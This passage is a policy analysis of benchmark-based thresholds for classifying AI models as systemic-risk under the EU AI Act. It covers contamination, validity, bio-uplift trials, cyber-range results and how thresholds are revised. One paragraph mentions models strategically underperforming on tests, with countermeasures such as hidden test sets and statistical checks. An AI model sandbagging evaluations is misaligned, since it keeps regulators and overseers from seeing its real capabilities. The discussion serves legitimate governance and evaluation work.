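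These examples come from difficult benchmarks, where errors are easy to miss because few people can check the answers. A regulator that wants to separate the leading models from the rest has to use difficult benchmarks too. But improvements in AI have made the errors easier to find. OpenAI and Epoch AI both used AI to look for them, and a regulator could do the same before giving a benchmark legal force.

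### Questions the model has seen before

*Contamination* means that test questions or their answers were in a model's training data, so the test can measure memory instead of ability. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 experiment with GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a website for programming competitions. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems published before 5 September 2021 but none of those published later.

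Newer models have the same problem. OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about tasks in SWE-bench Verified, with up to 15 messages per task. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini could do this when given only a task's identification number. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone.

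These results prove that the models had seen some of the tasks, but they don't show how much this raised their scores. A few memorized answers could be enough to move a model across a legal threshold. If GPT-4o had got four GPQA-diamond questions right from memory, its combined score without those answers would be about 0.93, below Mistral Large's 0.94.

Contamination, where a model has already seen the test questions, normally helps the model's company compete. Under a legal threshold, it could bring that company extra duties by inflating the model's score past the threshold. If the reference model, GPT-4o, had memorised the test, the threshold itself would be higher, and other models could escape the extra duties as a result.

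Keeping the questions secret would help, but Hobbhahn and colleagues want providers to be able to test their own models, which requires public questions. They suggest that the authority could also keep hidden test sets and offer them through an online service. A provider would then know roughly what to expect, and the authority could check whether the provider's model did much worse on the hidden questions than on the public ones.

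A provider may also lower a score on purpose, or a model may underperform strategically. To counter this, Hobbhahn and colleagues propose detailed test instructions, a ban on training models on the test questions to raise or lower their scores, statistical checks, and reports from whistleblowers. They also propose that the authority's result replace the provider's if the authority gets substantially better performance with the same methods.

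### Does the test measure the right ability?

Even a test with correct answers, fresh questions and plenty of tokens may measure the wrong thing. GPQA-diamond consists of science questions with four options each, so a model that knew a quarter of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 44%, close to GPT-4o's result. A model could reach the 40% gate by knowing 20% of the answers and guessing the rest. A model that knew none of the answers but could rule out two options on every question would score about 50%, though eliminating options is less useful in a laboratory than in an exam.

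Researchers call this a problem of construct validity. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how seriously benchmark creators take it. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for benchmarks of language models, which left 2,189 papers. A small OpenAI model narrowed these to 522, and 29 experts read those and kept 445 for the full review.

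Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness", which people understand differently. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that their benchmark was valid, and only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. For the other 84%, readers would have to work out for themselves whether a two-point lead could be due to chance.

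Bean and colleagues illustrate the problem with AIME, an American mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. Its questions use numbers chosen to be easy to work with by hand. A benchmark that reuses them would therefore be a poor measure of how well a model handles larger numbers, although both kinds of question look like tests of mathematics.

The review has its own weaknesses. When two reviewers read the same papers, their agreement averaged 0.52, on an index where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The small model used for screening may also have missed some relevant papers. A bigger limitation for a regulator is that the review's percentages are averages over hundreds of benchmarks, most of which nobody would propose for a law. They don't directly apply to GPQA or HumanEval, because GPQA appeared at a conference the review didn't cover and HumanEval was a preprint.

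Eriksson and colleagues took a broader and less systematic approach. They started with well-known papers, followed citations in both directions, and collected about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticise benchmarks. They sorted the criticisms into nine groups, including poor documentation, contamination, commercial pressure and the neglect of languages other than English.

One example is a program that detected collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy. Many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest drain as treatment, and the program was detecting the drain. Without those images, its performance fell by more than 20%. It performed worst on untreated patients, who are the ones a hospital needs it to find.

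Because Eriksson and colleagues looked for criticism of benchmarks, their review can show what goes wrong but not how often. Some of the studies they describe give counts. In one, only 4 of 24 leading benchmarks came with the scripts needed to reproduce the results, and no more than 10 had multiple runs or reported statistical significance.

They conclude that benchmarks are "currently ill-suited to single-handedly (or primarily) carry the burden" of the assurances that policymakers want. This is notable because all seven work for the Joint Research Centre, and three edited the study by Hobbhahn and colleagues. The two positions are compatible, though, because Hobbhahn and colleagues refer readers to the review, recommend choosing benchmarks with care, and want any policy based on their method to allow for replacing that method when a better one appears.

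Validity is harder to deal with than luck because more data doesn't help. With 20,000 multiple-choice questions instead of 198, the standard error at 44% would fall to about a third of a percentage point, but the regulator still wouldn't know whether the score reflects anything beyond skill at multiple-choice questions.

### Stable rankings and unstable lines

In reply to many of these worries, Hobbhahn and colleagues reasonably argue that errors rarely change the ranking of models much. They cite research that found the same order of models on a different benchmark, and their own robustness tests also support the claim. FrontierMath may be another example. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary on a news aggregator, the corrections raised all the scores but left the rankings broadly similar.

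This is good news for anyone who wants a league table. It is less comforting for a provider near a legal threshold. Take the mildest of the robustness tests, which used random errors with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. With the published weights, the resulting error in a model's combined score is

0.025 × √(2.60² + 3.27² + 2.30² + 1.98²) ≈ 0.13,

which is about the same as the standard error from luck. Only about 9 of the 528 pairs of models changed places.

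If the threshold is fixed at GPT-4o's score of 0.993, errors of that size could move some of the other 32 models across it. The table shows the chance of this for each of the four closest models, assuming that the errors follow a bell curve.

| Model | Combined score | Original side of the line | Chance of changing sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.108 | Above | 19% |
| Mistral Large | 0.942 | Below | 35% |
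| GPT-4o mini | 0.798 | Below | 7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0.739 | Below | 2% |

The chance that at least one model changes sides of the threshold is about 52%. So even when the ranking of models is almost perfectly stable, it can be more likely than not that at least one company gets the wrong legal status.

The same figures are also reassuring, because the problem is confined to the four models closest to the threshold. Luck almost certainly hasn't put any of the other 28 on the wrong side, so a regulator could concentrate on testing those four with more questions.

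Stable rankings help more when an error affects every model in the same direction. If correcting a benchmark raises all the scores, a fixed threshold such as 50% will start to apply to models that haven't changed. A threshold based on a reference model avoids most of this problem if the regulator also rescores the reference model on the corrected questions.

Stable rankings and extra questions for borderline models would not have helped with DeepSeek-R1. Its score was 3.65 below the threshold, or about 28 standard errors, so a regulator that re-examined only close cases would have skipped it.

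## Does a high capability score show that a model poses a systemic risk?

Even if a regulator has removed all of these errors and a model's high score on virology questions reflects a lot of knowledge about virology, the score alone doesn't show a systemic risk. The regulator would also have to show, with different evidence for each step, that the model performs well outside the test, that it gives real help to someone who wants to do harm, and that this help leads to harm on a large scale.

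| Step | What has to be true | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| From score to real capability | The model can do the task with the obstacles that a test leaves out | Realistic simulations with strong elicitation |
| From capability to added help | People achieve more with the model than with search engines, books and existing software | Trials that compare people with and without the model |
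| From added help to harm at scale | Enough people misuse the model, or one misuse does enough damage, and defences fail | User numbers, records of incidents, information about attackers and defences |

Researchers call the added help *uplift*. If *N* people attempt something harmful, and a model raises each person's chance of success from *p*₀ to *p*₁, then on average

extra successes = *N*(*p*₁ − *p*₀).

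Suppose a model makes success 1.4 times as likely. If 1,000 people each had a 1% chance of success without it, about 14 would succeed with it instead of 10. If each had a one-in-a-million chance, the model would add almost no successes. A capability score gives some idea of the chance of success with the model (*p*₁), but not of the chance without it (*p*₀) or the number of people who try (*N*). A helpful model could also increase *N* by leading people to try who otherwise never would have.

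### Novices in a biology laboratory

By mid-2025, scores on biology questions gave good reason to worry. The Virology Capabilities Test asks about practical problems in virology experiments, and the leading model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on it, according to Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They tested whether models of that period, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, would help novices with eight sets of biology tasks on a computer. Accuracy rose from about 5% with only the internet to over 17% with the models. (The paper calls this "4.16×" more accurate, but that figure fits the ratio of the odds. The ratio of the accuracies is about 3.5.)

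Novices with the models even beat experts without them on three of the four sets where a comparison was possible. But the time limits favored the novices, who had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question. Only ten people did the written and multiple-choice tasks.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this help carries over to physical work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet and language models (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). For eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that model the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing virus particles that carry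 a gene for a fluorescent protein.

The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without safety classifiers. Even so, 4 of the people with the models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of those without them (6.6%). The table shows this result alongside some from the computer-based tasks.

| Task | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
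| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Long-Form Virology (a design task on a computer) | 58.2% | 53.4% |
| Growing cells in the laboratory | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| All three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The last row is weak evidence that the models were useless, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group to complete the sequence. Only 6.6% did, which left the trial with about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Doubled odds would have meant nine or ten successes in the group with the models instead of about five, a difference that a regulator would probably care about.

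Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. People who had them got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. The difference in growing cells narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance, but met it among people who attended nearly every session. In an analysis added after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that models make success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a small hindrance and a large benefit.

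Several things may explain why the models helped so much less than their scores on the question sets would suggest. Experts write these questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. Some skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. The models also often gave wrong sequences when participants asked which pieces of DNA to order. This is a failure of capability under realistic conditions, and better prompting might not have fixed it.

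The trial can't show how dangerous these models were. In some ways it was easier than a real attack, which would require obtaining materials and connecting all the steps. But a real attacker might also have more experience, more time or a newer model, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. The Frontier Model Forum, through which AI companies cooperate on safety, helped fund the trial and had a seat on the advisory board. The researchers registered their plan in advance and assessed samples without knowing which group they came from, which limits how much a funder could influence the result.

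These results are more modest than DSIT, the UK's science ministry, suggests in its announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, which credits AI systems with helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work "that would previously have been out of reach". In the trial, more than half of the people without language models managed to grow cells, and almost nobody in either group completed the whole sequence.

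### From single exploits to a whole network

Cyberattacks are easier to test realistically, because both the attack and its target are on computers. The standard test is a set of *capture-the-flag* tasks, in which a model has to find a weakness in a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) criticises these tasks as unrealistic, too simple and poor at representing defenders' monitoring. It describes how the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, began building *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks where an attacker has to complete many steps in a row.

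In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, in only 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours.

The models also differed more on the range than on isolated tasks. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* reports that Mythos Preview scored broadly the same on isolated tasks as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. No model before Mythos Preview had finished the range, and it completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best.

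By May the isolated tasks were close to useless for telling the best models apart. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, even with a tight limit on tokens. It also finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. Its lead over the older version there could be luck, since two equally good versions would produce a result at least this favourable to the newer one almost a fifth of the time. But the newer version also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

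These networks were still easy targets, with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore built Zero Energy, a network with much stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, with a twelfth cut short by a technical fault.

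The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, even though in July it had achieved the best result on AISI's earlier ranges and nearly completed The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. A model can therefore come first on one realistic test and fail every attempt at a harder one.

Zero Energy is much better evidence of real capability than a question set, but the test had important gaps. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several of them:

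- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards.
- Automated software protected the network, but no security team watched it or responded.
- One Windows security feature was off because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to protect.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre therefore warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, but that measurement matters less when a model carries out the whole attack. A novice has almost no chance of taking over such a network alone, so nearly all of the model's success rate would count as uplift. A typical successful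 run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168.

The novice would still need a model without working safeguards, a way into a real network, and some luck avoiding the network's defenders. Safeguards offer little protection once someone can download a model and remove them. In July, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about seven months on the ranges. If that gap persisted, an open-weight model would match GPT-6 Astra around April 2027. AISI cautions that its comparison can't predict whether open models will repeat the latest jumps.

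### How many people use the model

The number of people who use a model affects *N*, so the Joint Research Centre's collection includes a separate study, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as Criterion for Systemic Risk*. The collection recommends considering reach alongside general capabilities and tests for specific dangers. The Act already gives reach some weight by presuming that a model has a high market impact once it has 10,000 registered business users.

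The number of users matters much more for some harms than for others. Suppose a chatbot changes the vote of one user in a thousand. With 5,000 users in a country it changes five votes, and with 50 million it changes 50,000, which could decide an election. The model's persuasive ability is the same in both cases. The number of users matters less for biological weapons, because a single user who succeeded in making one might cause mass harm. A model with a few hundred users could then be more dangerous than one with millions, if one of those few hundred intended to make such a weapon.

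The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers both kinds of risk. It is part of the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted and that providers can follow to comply with the AI Act. The chapter lists the number of users, including people who use the model through another company's product, as a possible source of risk. It also lists "asymmetric impact", where a few people can cause disproportionate harm.

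Counting registered business users would miss much of a model's reach. One business customer may have ten million customers of its own, and a provider may not know how many people run a model that anyone can download. Reach also changes after release, without any change in the model's scores.

### Testing for the danger itself

General scores leave much open, so a regulator could test for particular dangers instead. Vanschoren (2025) examines this option for the Joint Research Centre in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*. Vanschoren, who also worked on the combined score from four benchmarks, argues that high capability does not necessarily mean high risk, and that a model less capable than the leading ones can still be dangerous.

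He finds that the available tests are very uneven across the four risks that the Code of Practice singles out:

| Risk | State of the tests, according to Vanschoren |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Quite mature |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Several efforts under way |
| Harmful manipulation | Early stages |
| Loss of human control over a model | Early stages |

Vanschoren cites a survey of 144 safety evaluations, but many of them are very narrow, and many contain questions written by language models, which can be unreliable. Traditional safety research has also paid more attention to biased or offensive content than to the misuse that the Code emphasises. Companies have their own methods, but there are few common standards. Fixed tests can also miss dangers nobody has foreseen, so Vanschoren wants experts to attack the models as well.

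The term "safety benchmark" also covers tests of very different things. Some measure whether a model can carry out an attack. Others, such as AI Luminate from the industry group MLCommons, measure how well it resists prompts that ask for dangerous or illegal output. Vanschoren notes that many models fail more than 10% of the time on AI Luminate. But a model that gives instructions for making a poison would fail such a test even if the instructions were useless, and a model may pass only because of refusal training, which usually leaves the capability in place.

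Vanschoren proposes limiting the cost by testing in two tiers. Every general-purpose model would undergo cheap tests of general capability, plus some efficient tests for manipulation and loss of control. Models that exceed a capability threshold or are intended for high-risk uses, such as medical diagnosis, would then undergo expensive tests for specific dangers. A model that falls below the threshold and shows no warning signs would normally skip the expensive tests.

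This is a sensible way to save money, but it partly undermines his own argument. The cheap tier would not test for biological or cyber capabilities, so a model with mediocre general scores but dangerous virology capabilities might not be given the tests designed to detect them, unless its developer intended it for a sensitive field.

It is also unclear how to combine the results. Vanschoren recommends a "dual-trigger" system that classifies models by a combination of high general capabilities and demonstrated harmful tendencies. If a model must have both, a highly capable model that refuses every harmful request would escape the extra duties. If either is enough, the system would also cover a weak model with only minor harmful tendencies. His argument that weaker models can be dangerous fits the second reading better, but that reading would need a high threshold for what counts as harmful.

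### What developers measure and what they judge

Developers already have to decide when a model is too dangerous to release without stronger protections. OpenAI grades models on a scale where Critical is above High. In August 2026, it said it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity. In September, it classified the model as Critical.

"Cannot rule out" means that the evidence is too weak to show that a model is safe, which a company could say before running any tests. "Has reached" means that the evidence is strong enough to show that the model is dangerous. Acting on "cannot rule out" protects the public sooner but restricts some models that turn out to be harmless.

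OpenAI had reasoned similarly before. Its models' success rate on capture-the-flag tasks rose from 27% for GPT-5 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, according to IT Magazine's *OpenAI verschärft Sicherheitskonzept für eigene KI-Modelle*. OpenAI then decided to plan for future models as if they could support very powerful attacks. To make that decision, it had to go beyond the measured scores and judge where the trend was heading and how bad a mistake would be.

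AISI's Zero Energy results arrived about three months after the Critical rating. The Romanian news site cursdeguvernare.ro, in *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, writes that the models' behaviour in the test supports OpenAI's assessment. Evidence from an outside body is valuable, especially since the models invented their own methods of attack. Someone still has to judge whether a success against a network with no security team is enough to rate a model Critical.

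Anthropic has had to make harder judgements about biology. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic found notable uplift in planning to acquire biological weapons in its own trials, and that this contributed to its decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. They also point out that earlier uplift studies had only around eight to ten participants. One or two unusually able people could change the result of a study that small.

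In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had reached one of its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but not the next one, which concerns novel weapons. A company can measure how well a model answers questions about known pathogens, or how good a plan people write with its help, but it can't ethically test whether a well-funded group would manage to make a new weapon. Experts therefore have to rely on indirect evidence to draw the line between the two thresholds, and other experts might draw it elsewhere.

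### Tiers that have to be measurable

The Code of Practice sets out a more orderly way for its signatories to make such decisions. For each of the four specified risks, a provider has to define *systemic risk tiers*, or levels of danger, in advance. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The provider also has to describe the protections it would need at each tier and estimate when its models will pass the highest tier reached so far.

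A tier defined as "the model takes over a defended test network in at least 10 of 20 runs" would be measurable if the network were described precisely enough for someone else to repeat the test, unlike one defined as "the model could cause a catastrophic cyberattack." It is easy to check whether a model meets the measurable tier, but that tier relies on the provider's argument that the test network represents real networks well.

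The provider then decides whether the risk is acceptable, allowing a safety margin for errors such as weak elicitation. If the risk is unacceptable, the provider must reduce it before going ahead. The Code requires the tiers to be measurable, but it lets the provider express the estimated risk in words such as "moderate". A signatory could therefore start with a precise measurement, end with a loosely defined judgement, and still follow the Code.

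Under the Code, each signatory chooses its own tiers. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI each have their own framework, and in 2025 Vanschoren found no common standard among them. There is no way to convert OpenAI's Critical level into a level on Anthropic's scale for biology, or to tell whether two companies' cyber tiers are equally strict. Signatories must give the AI Office their full frameworks but need to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Outsiders may therefore be unable to check whether a tier is measurable.

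Benchmark scores have a more direct role in an exemption. A provider can skip some of the work, such as hiring outside evaluators, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been through the process. The new model must score no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on tests of general capabilities and on tests specific to the risk. It must also have no new way to cause harm, and there must be no other known reason to think it more dangerous.

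If a new model scores lower than an older one on every relevant test and the two are otherwise alike, the new model probably gives attackers no more help than the older one did. This inference is much easier than inferring harm from a high score, because it doesn't require knowing how much harm either model would cause. It can still fail if the tests miss a new ability or if the older model was more dangerous than anyone realised.

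### General scores or specific tests?

The case for a general threshold is that dangerous skills tend to come with general ability. Writing an exploit takes programming, planning and persistence, which also help with ordinary software work. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. It calculated a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks in general, using data from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems.

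A general threshold can also cover a model whose dangers nobody has thought to test for. It fits the Act, which ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models. For this reason, the experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have the extra duties.

Two skills can improve at the same pace even if different models are best at each. Suppose that general ability and a dangerous skill both follow a bell curve across 100 models, with a correlation of 0.68, the median Epoch AI found between benchmarks in different categories. If a regulator picked the 10 models with the highest general scores, it would include only four or five of the 10 that are best at the dangerous skill. With a correlation of 0.9, which may be more realistic for a good combined score, it would include about seven.

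People who favour specific tests would point to the models it missed and the harmless ones it caught. They could add that a provider deserves to know what danger justifies its duties. If a regulator cites a successful attack on a simulated network, the provider can examine the test and dispute it, or make the model safer, but if the only evidence is a high score on science and mathematics questions, the provider can do little except make the model worse at those subjects.

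Relying only on specific tests is a problem because they are least developed for manipulation and loss of control, and the best ones for biology are slow. The laboratory trial ran for eight weeks, and OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model before it ended. By the time a regulator had the results of such a trial, people would already be using newer models.

The better approach depends on what the trigger makes a provider do. If the provider mainly has to test for specific dangers, a general score is a reasonable trigger, because a false alarm wastes only some money and a few weeks of work. A high general score is much too weak a reason to keep a model off the market. The AI Act's extra duties fall between these extremes because they include both testing for dangers and lasting obligations on security and incident reporting. A general threshold for these duties is easier to defend if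 a specific test can also make them apply to a specialised model that scores below it.

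## How could a capability threshold be kept current and enforceable?

A regulator that picked good tests and a sensible threshold in 2025 would already have had to replace some of the tests. It might also have had to move the threshold, depending on whether the law is meant to cover the leading models or the dangerous ones.

### How long a test lasts

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose treating a benchmark as saturated once the three most capable models are all within one percentage point of the highest possible score. The authority would then phase it out.

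The basket of tests that the Joint Research Centre proposed in 2025 aged quickly. The Centre already thought that HumanEval might be saturated and that MMLU-Pro might be close, but it described GPQA-diamond as "clearly not saturated". GPT-4o scored 43.9% on GPQA-diamond in the Centre's trial, and in September 2026 OpenAI reported a score of 96%. OpenAI also stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, four months after the proposal was published.

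Much harder tests haven't lasted long either. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest set of problems in FrontierMath, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. Epoch AI corrected the problems in between and cut them from 50 to 43, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections can't explain most of the rise. In FrontierMath as a whole, 42% of the problems were faulty. Even if the same share of Tier 4 had been impossible to solve as written, a perfect model would still have scored 58% at the launch.

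Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated, but it might not count as saturated under the one-point rule. Each of the 43 problems is worth 2.3 points, so all three leading models would need perfect scores. On a single run of GPQA-diamond, each model could get only one of the 198 questions wrong. Faulty questions can keep a saturated test in use even longer. For example, the flaws in SWE-bench Verified might prevent even a perfect programmer from scoring near 99%. Hobbhahn and colleagues would let the regulator lower the ceiling in such cases, but someone would then have to decide how many questions are faulty.

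A saturated test can still be useful for a low threshold. GPQA-diamond has 198 questions, so a score of 96% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, which makes the test a poor way to rank the leading models. It can still show whether a model scores above GPT-4o's 43.9%. A regulator could keep the same tests for years if its threshold is low, but it will always need new ones if it wants to separate the leading models from those just behind them.

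### Revising the threshold every six months

Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks, thresholds and test instructions every six months, perhaps with the help of an expert group. If a regulator had adopted FrontierMath Tier 4 when it launched, this schedule would have given the regulator two chances to add a harder test before GPT-6 Astra's result.

EU law-making is slower than that. The table shows three ways to make such a change.

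| Route | Time | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the AI Act | Just over eight months for the Digital Omnibus | Yes |
| Delegated act | Drafting, then normally three to six months for objections | Yes |
| Guidelines | About three months from draft to final text in 2025 | No |

The first figure comes from White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, which says the amendment was proposed on 19 November 2025 and took effect on 27 July 2026. Article 97 of the AI Act gives the European Parliament and the Council three months to object to a delegated act, and either can extend this by another three. A basket that the Commission adopted in January might therefore take effect in April, or only in July, when the next revision would be due.

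Guidelines are quicker. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, the Commission released its draft guidelines on general-purpose models in April 2025 and the final version on 18 July. They aren't binding, though the Commission bases its enforcement on them. One compromise would be to set the method in a delegated act and list the benchmarks in guidelines. However, a provider whose model crossed the threshold because of a newly listed test would have reason to challenge the result in court.

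Whether a threshold stays current can depend more on political priorities than on procedure. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that an internal Commission document gave low priority to the criteria for designating models with systemic risk. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among the priorities, and says it is unclear whether the low-priority items would have to wait beyond 2026. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that by April the Commission still hadn't committed to updating the compute threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to.

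How much a delay matters depends on whether the threshold or the test is out of date. An old threshold aimed at the leading models will also cover some that have fallen behind, which costs their providers money, but it will still cover the leaders. A saturated test is a bigger problem because no threshold on it can separate the leaders from the rest.

Frequent revision also makes it harder for developers to plan, because a company that starts training a model in January and releases it in August can't know in January where the threshold will be at release. The regulator would also have to test the reference model again on every new benchmark, and the model's developer may have withdrawn it by then. To prevent this, the regulator would need guaranteed access to the model, or a reference model whose parameters it can download and keep.

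### A line that follows the leaders

Hobbhahn and colleagues propose setting the threshold between the weakest of the "most advanced" models and the strongest of the others. As the most advanced models improve, the threshold rises and some models drop below it. In their trial, replacing GPT-4o with o1-preview as the reference model would cut the number of models that reach the threshold from nine to two. Seven models, including DeepSeek-V3, would leave the regulated class even though their capabilities had not changed.

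There is a reasonable case for dropping older models from supervision. The Act's definition refers to the most advanced models, and the AI Office doesn't have the staff to supervise every model that was once advanced. An older model may also add little danger once better ones are available. For example, a novice hacker who can use a new model that gives him a 50% chance of success gains nothing from an old one that gives him 20%.

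This argument assumes that the hacker can get the new model to help. If the new model's safeguards work and the old model's don't, the old model's 20% is what matters. A provider that no longer has to report incidents or reduce risks also has less reason to maintain the safeguards on its old models, so those models could become the easiest to misuse.

A moving threshold could also favour companies that trail the leaders. If the threshold were set just below the leading models' capabilities, a company that stayed seven months behind, like the best open-weight models on AISI's simulated networks, might never reach it, even though it would eventually release models that could do everything the leaders' models had done.

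The alternative is a fixed line tied to harm, such as a tier based on taking over a defended test network. A model that crossed this line would stay regulated regardless of what other companies released. Providers would know the standard years in advance, and the test would still work after every leading model had passed it.

The main drawback of a fixed threshold is that the regulated class keeps growing. The EU's compute threshold is fixed, though it is a poor measure of harm, and Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models were expected to pass it in the coming months. A fixed threshold can also go out of date, because a network with good security today may look badly protected in five years. The regulator would then have a reason to revise the test because defences had changed, not because a better model had been released.

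A fixed line also fits badly with the Act's relative definition of high-impact capabilities. To adopt one, the Commission would probably have to use its power to designate models with an equivalent impact, or ask legislators to amend the Act. It could also use a moving line to determine which new models need thorough testing and a fixed line to determine when a provider's duties may end.

### When does a modified model count as new?

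Test results apply to a particular version of a model, but providers keep updating their models and other companies fine-tune them. Treating every small change as a new model would create excessive paperwork, but if no change counted, a company could make an assessed model far more capable and still rely on the old results.

Another study for the Joint Research Centre, by Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, proposes to measure how much the model's behaviour has changed. The tester uses ADeLe to find both versions' ability levels in the four broad domains from the study on general-purpose models, then adds up the differences, ignoring their signs:

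distance = Σ |new levelᵢ − old levelᵢ|.

The table shows an invented model that its provider updates twice.

| Version | Attention and search | Comprehension and expression | Learning and abstraction | Reasoning | Distance from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 0 |
| After one update | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| After two updates | 3.5 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 0.8 |

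If the regulator set the limit at 0.6, the model would count as new after the second update. Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider using only the largest single change, but that would be 0.4 after either update. They prefer the sum because successive changes add up, as long as later updates don't reverse earlier ones. The regulator has to compare each version with the last one it assessed, since neither update exceeds 0.6 on its own.

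Pacchiardi and colleagues don't recommend a limit. They consider it mostly a policy choice, which should take into account how many models would count as new at each level.

The distance treats losses like gains, so a model that became much worse at reasoning could count as new. That may be right for documentation, but it isn't a reason for new tests of dangerous capabilities. The measure can also miss narrow changes. Fine-tuning a model on virology might make it more dangerous while barely changing its levels in the four domains, none of which is knowledge. The measure also wouldn't detect fine-tuning that only stopped a model from refusing harmful requests, because this changes the model's propensities, not its capabilities. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding a profile of propensities but leave this for future work.

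They also describe a measure that compares answers question by question, which is better at finding changes in one field. In its simplest form, it is

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

Suppose both versions answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly and choose the same option on 90% of them. Two unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree on about 65% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2/3). The similarity is (0.90 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or about 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement. A regulator could apply this measure to virology questions alone. For general-purpose models, though, Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer ability profiles, because covering everything question by question would take a huge number of benchmarks.

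The Commission's guidelines use compute instead. A company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If the original provider makes the change, the Commission treats the result as the same model, no matter how differently it behaves, and the provider's duties continue.

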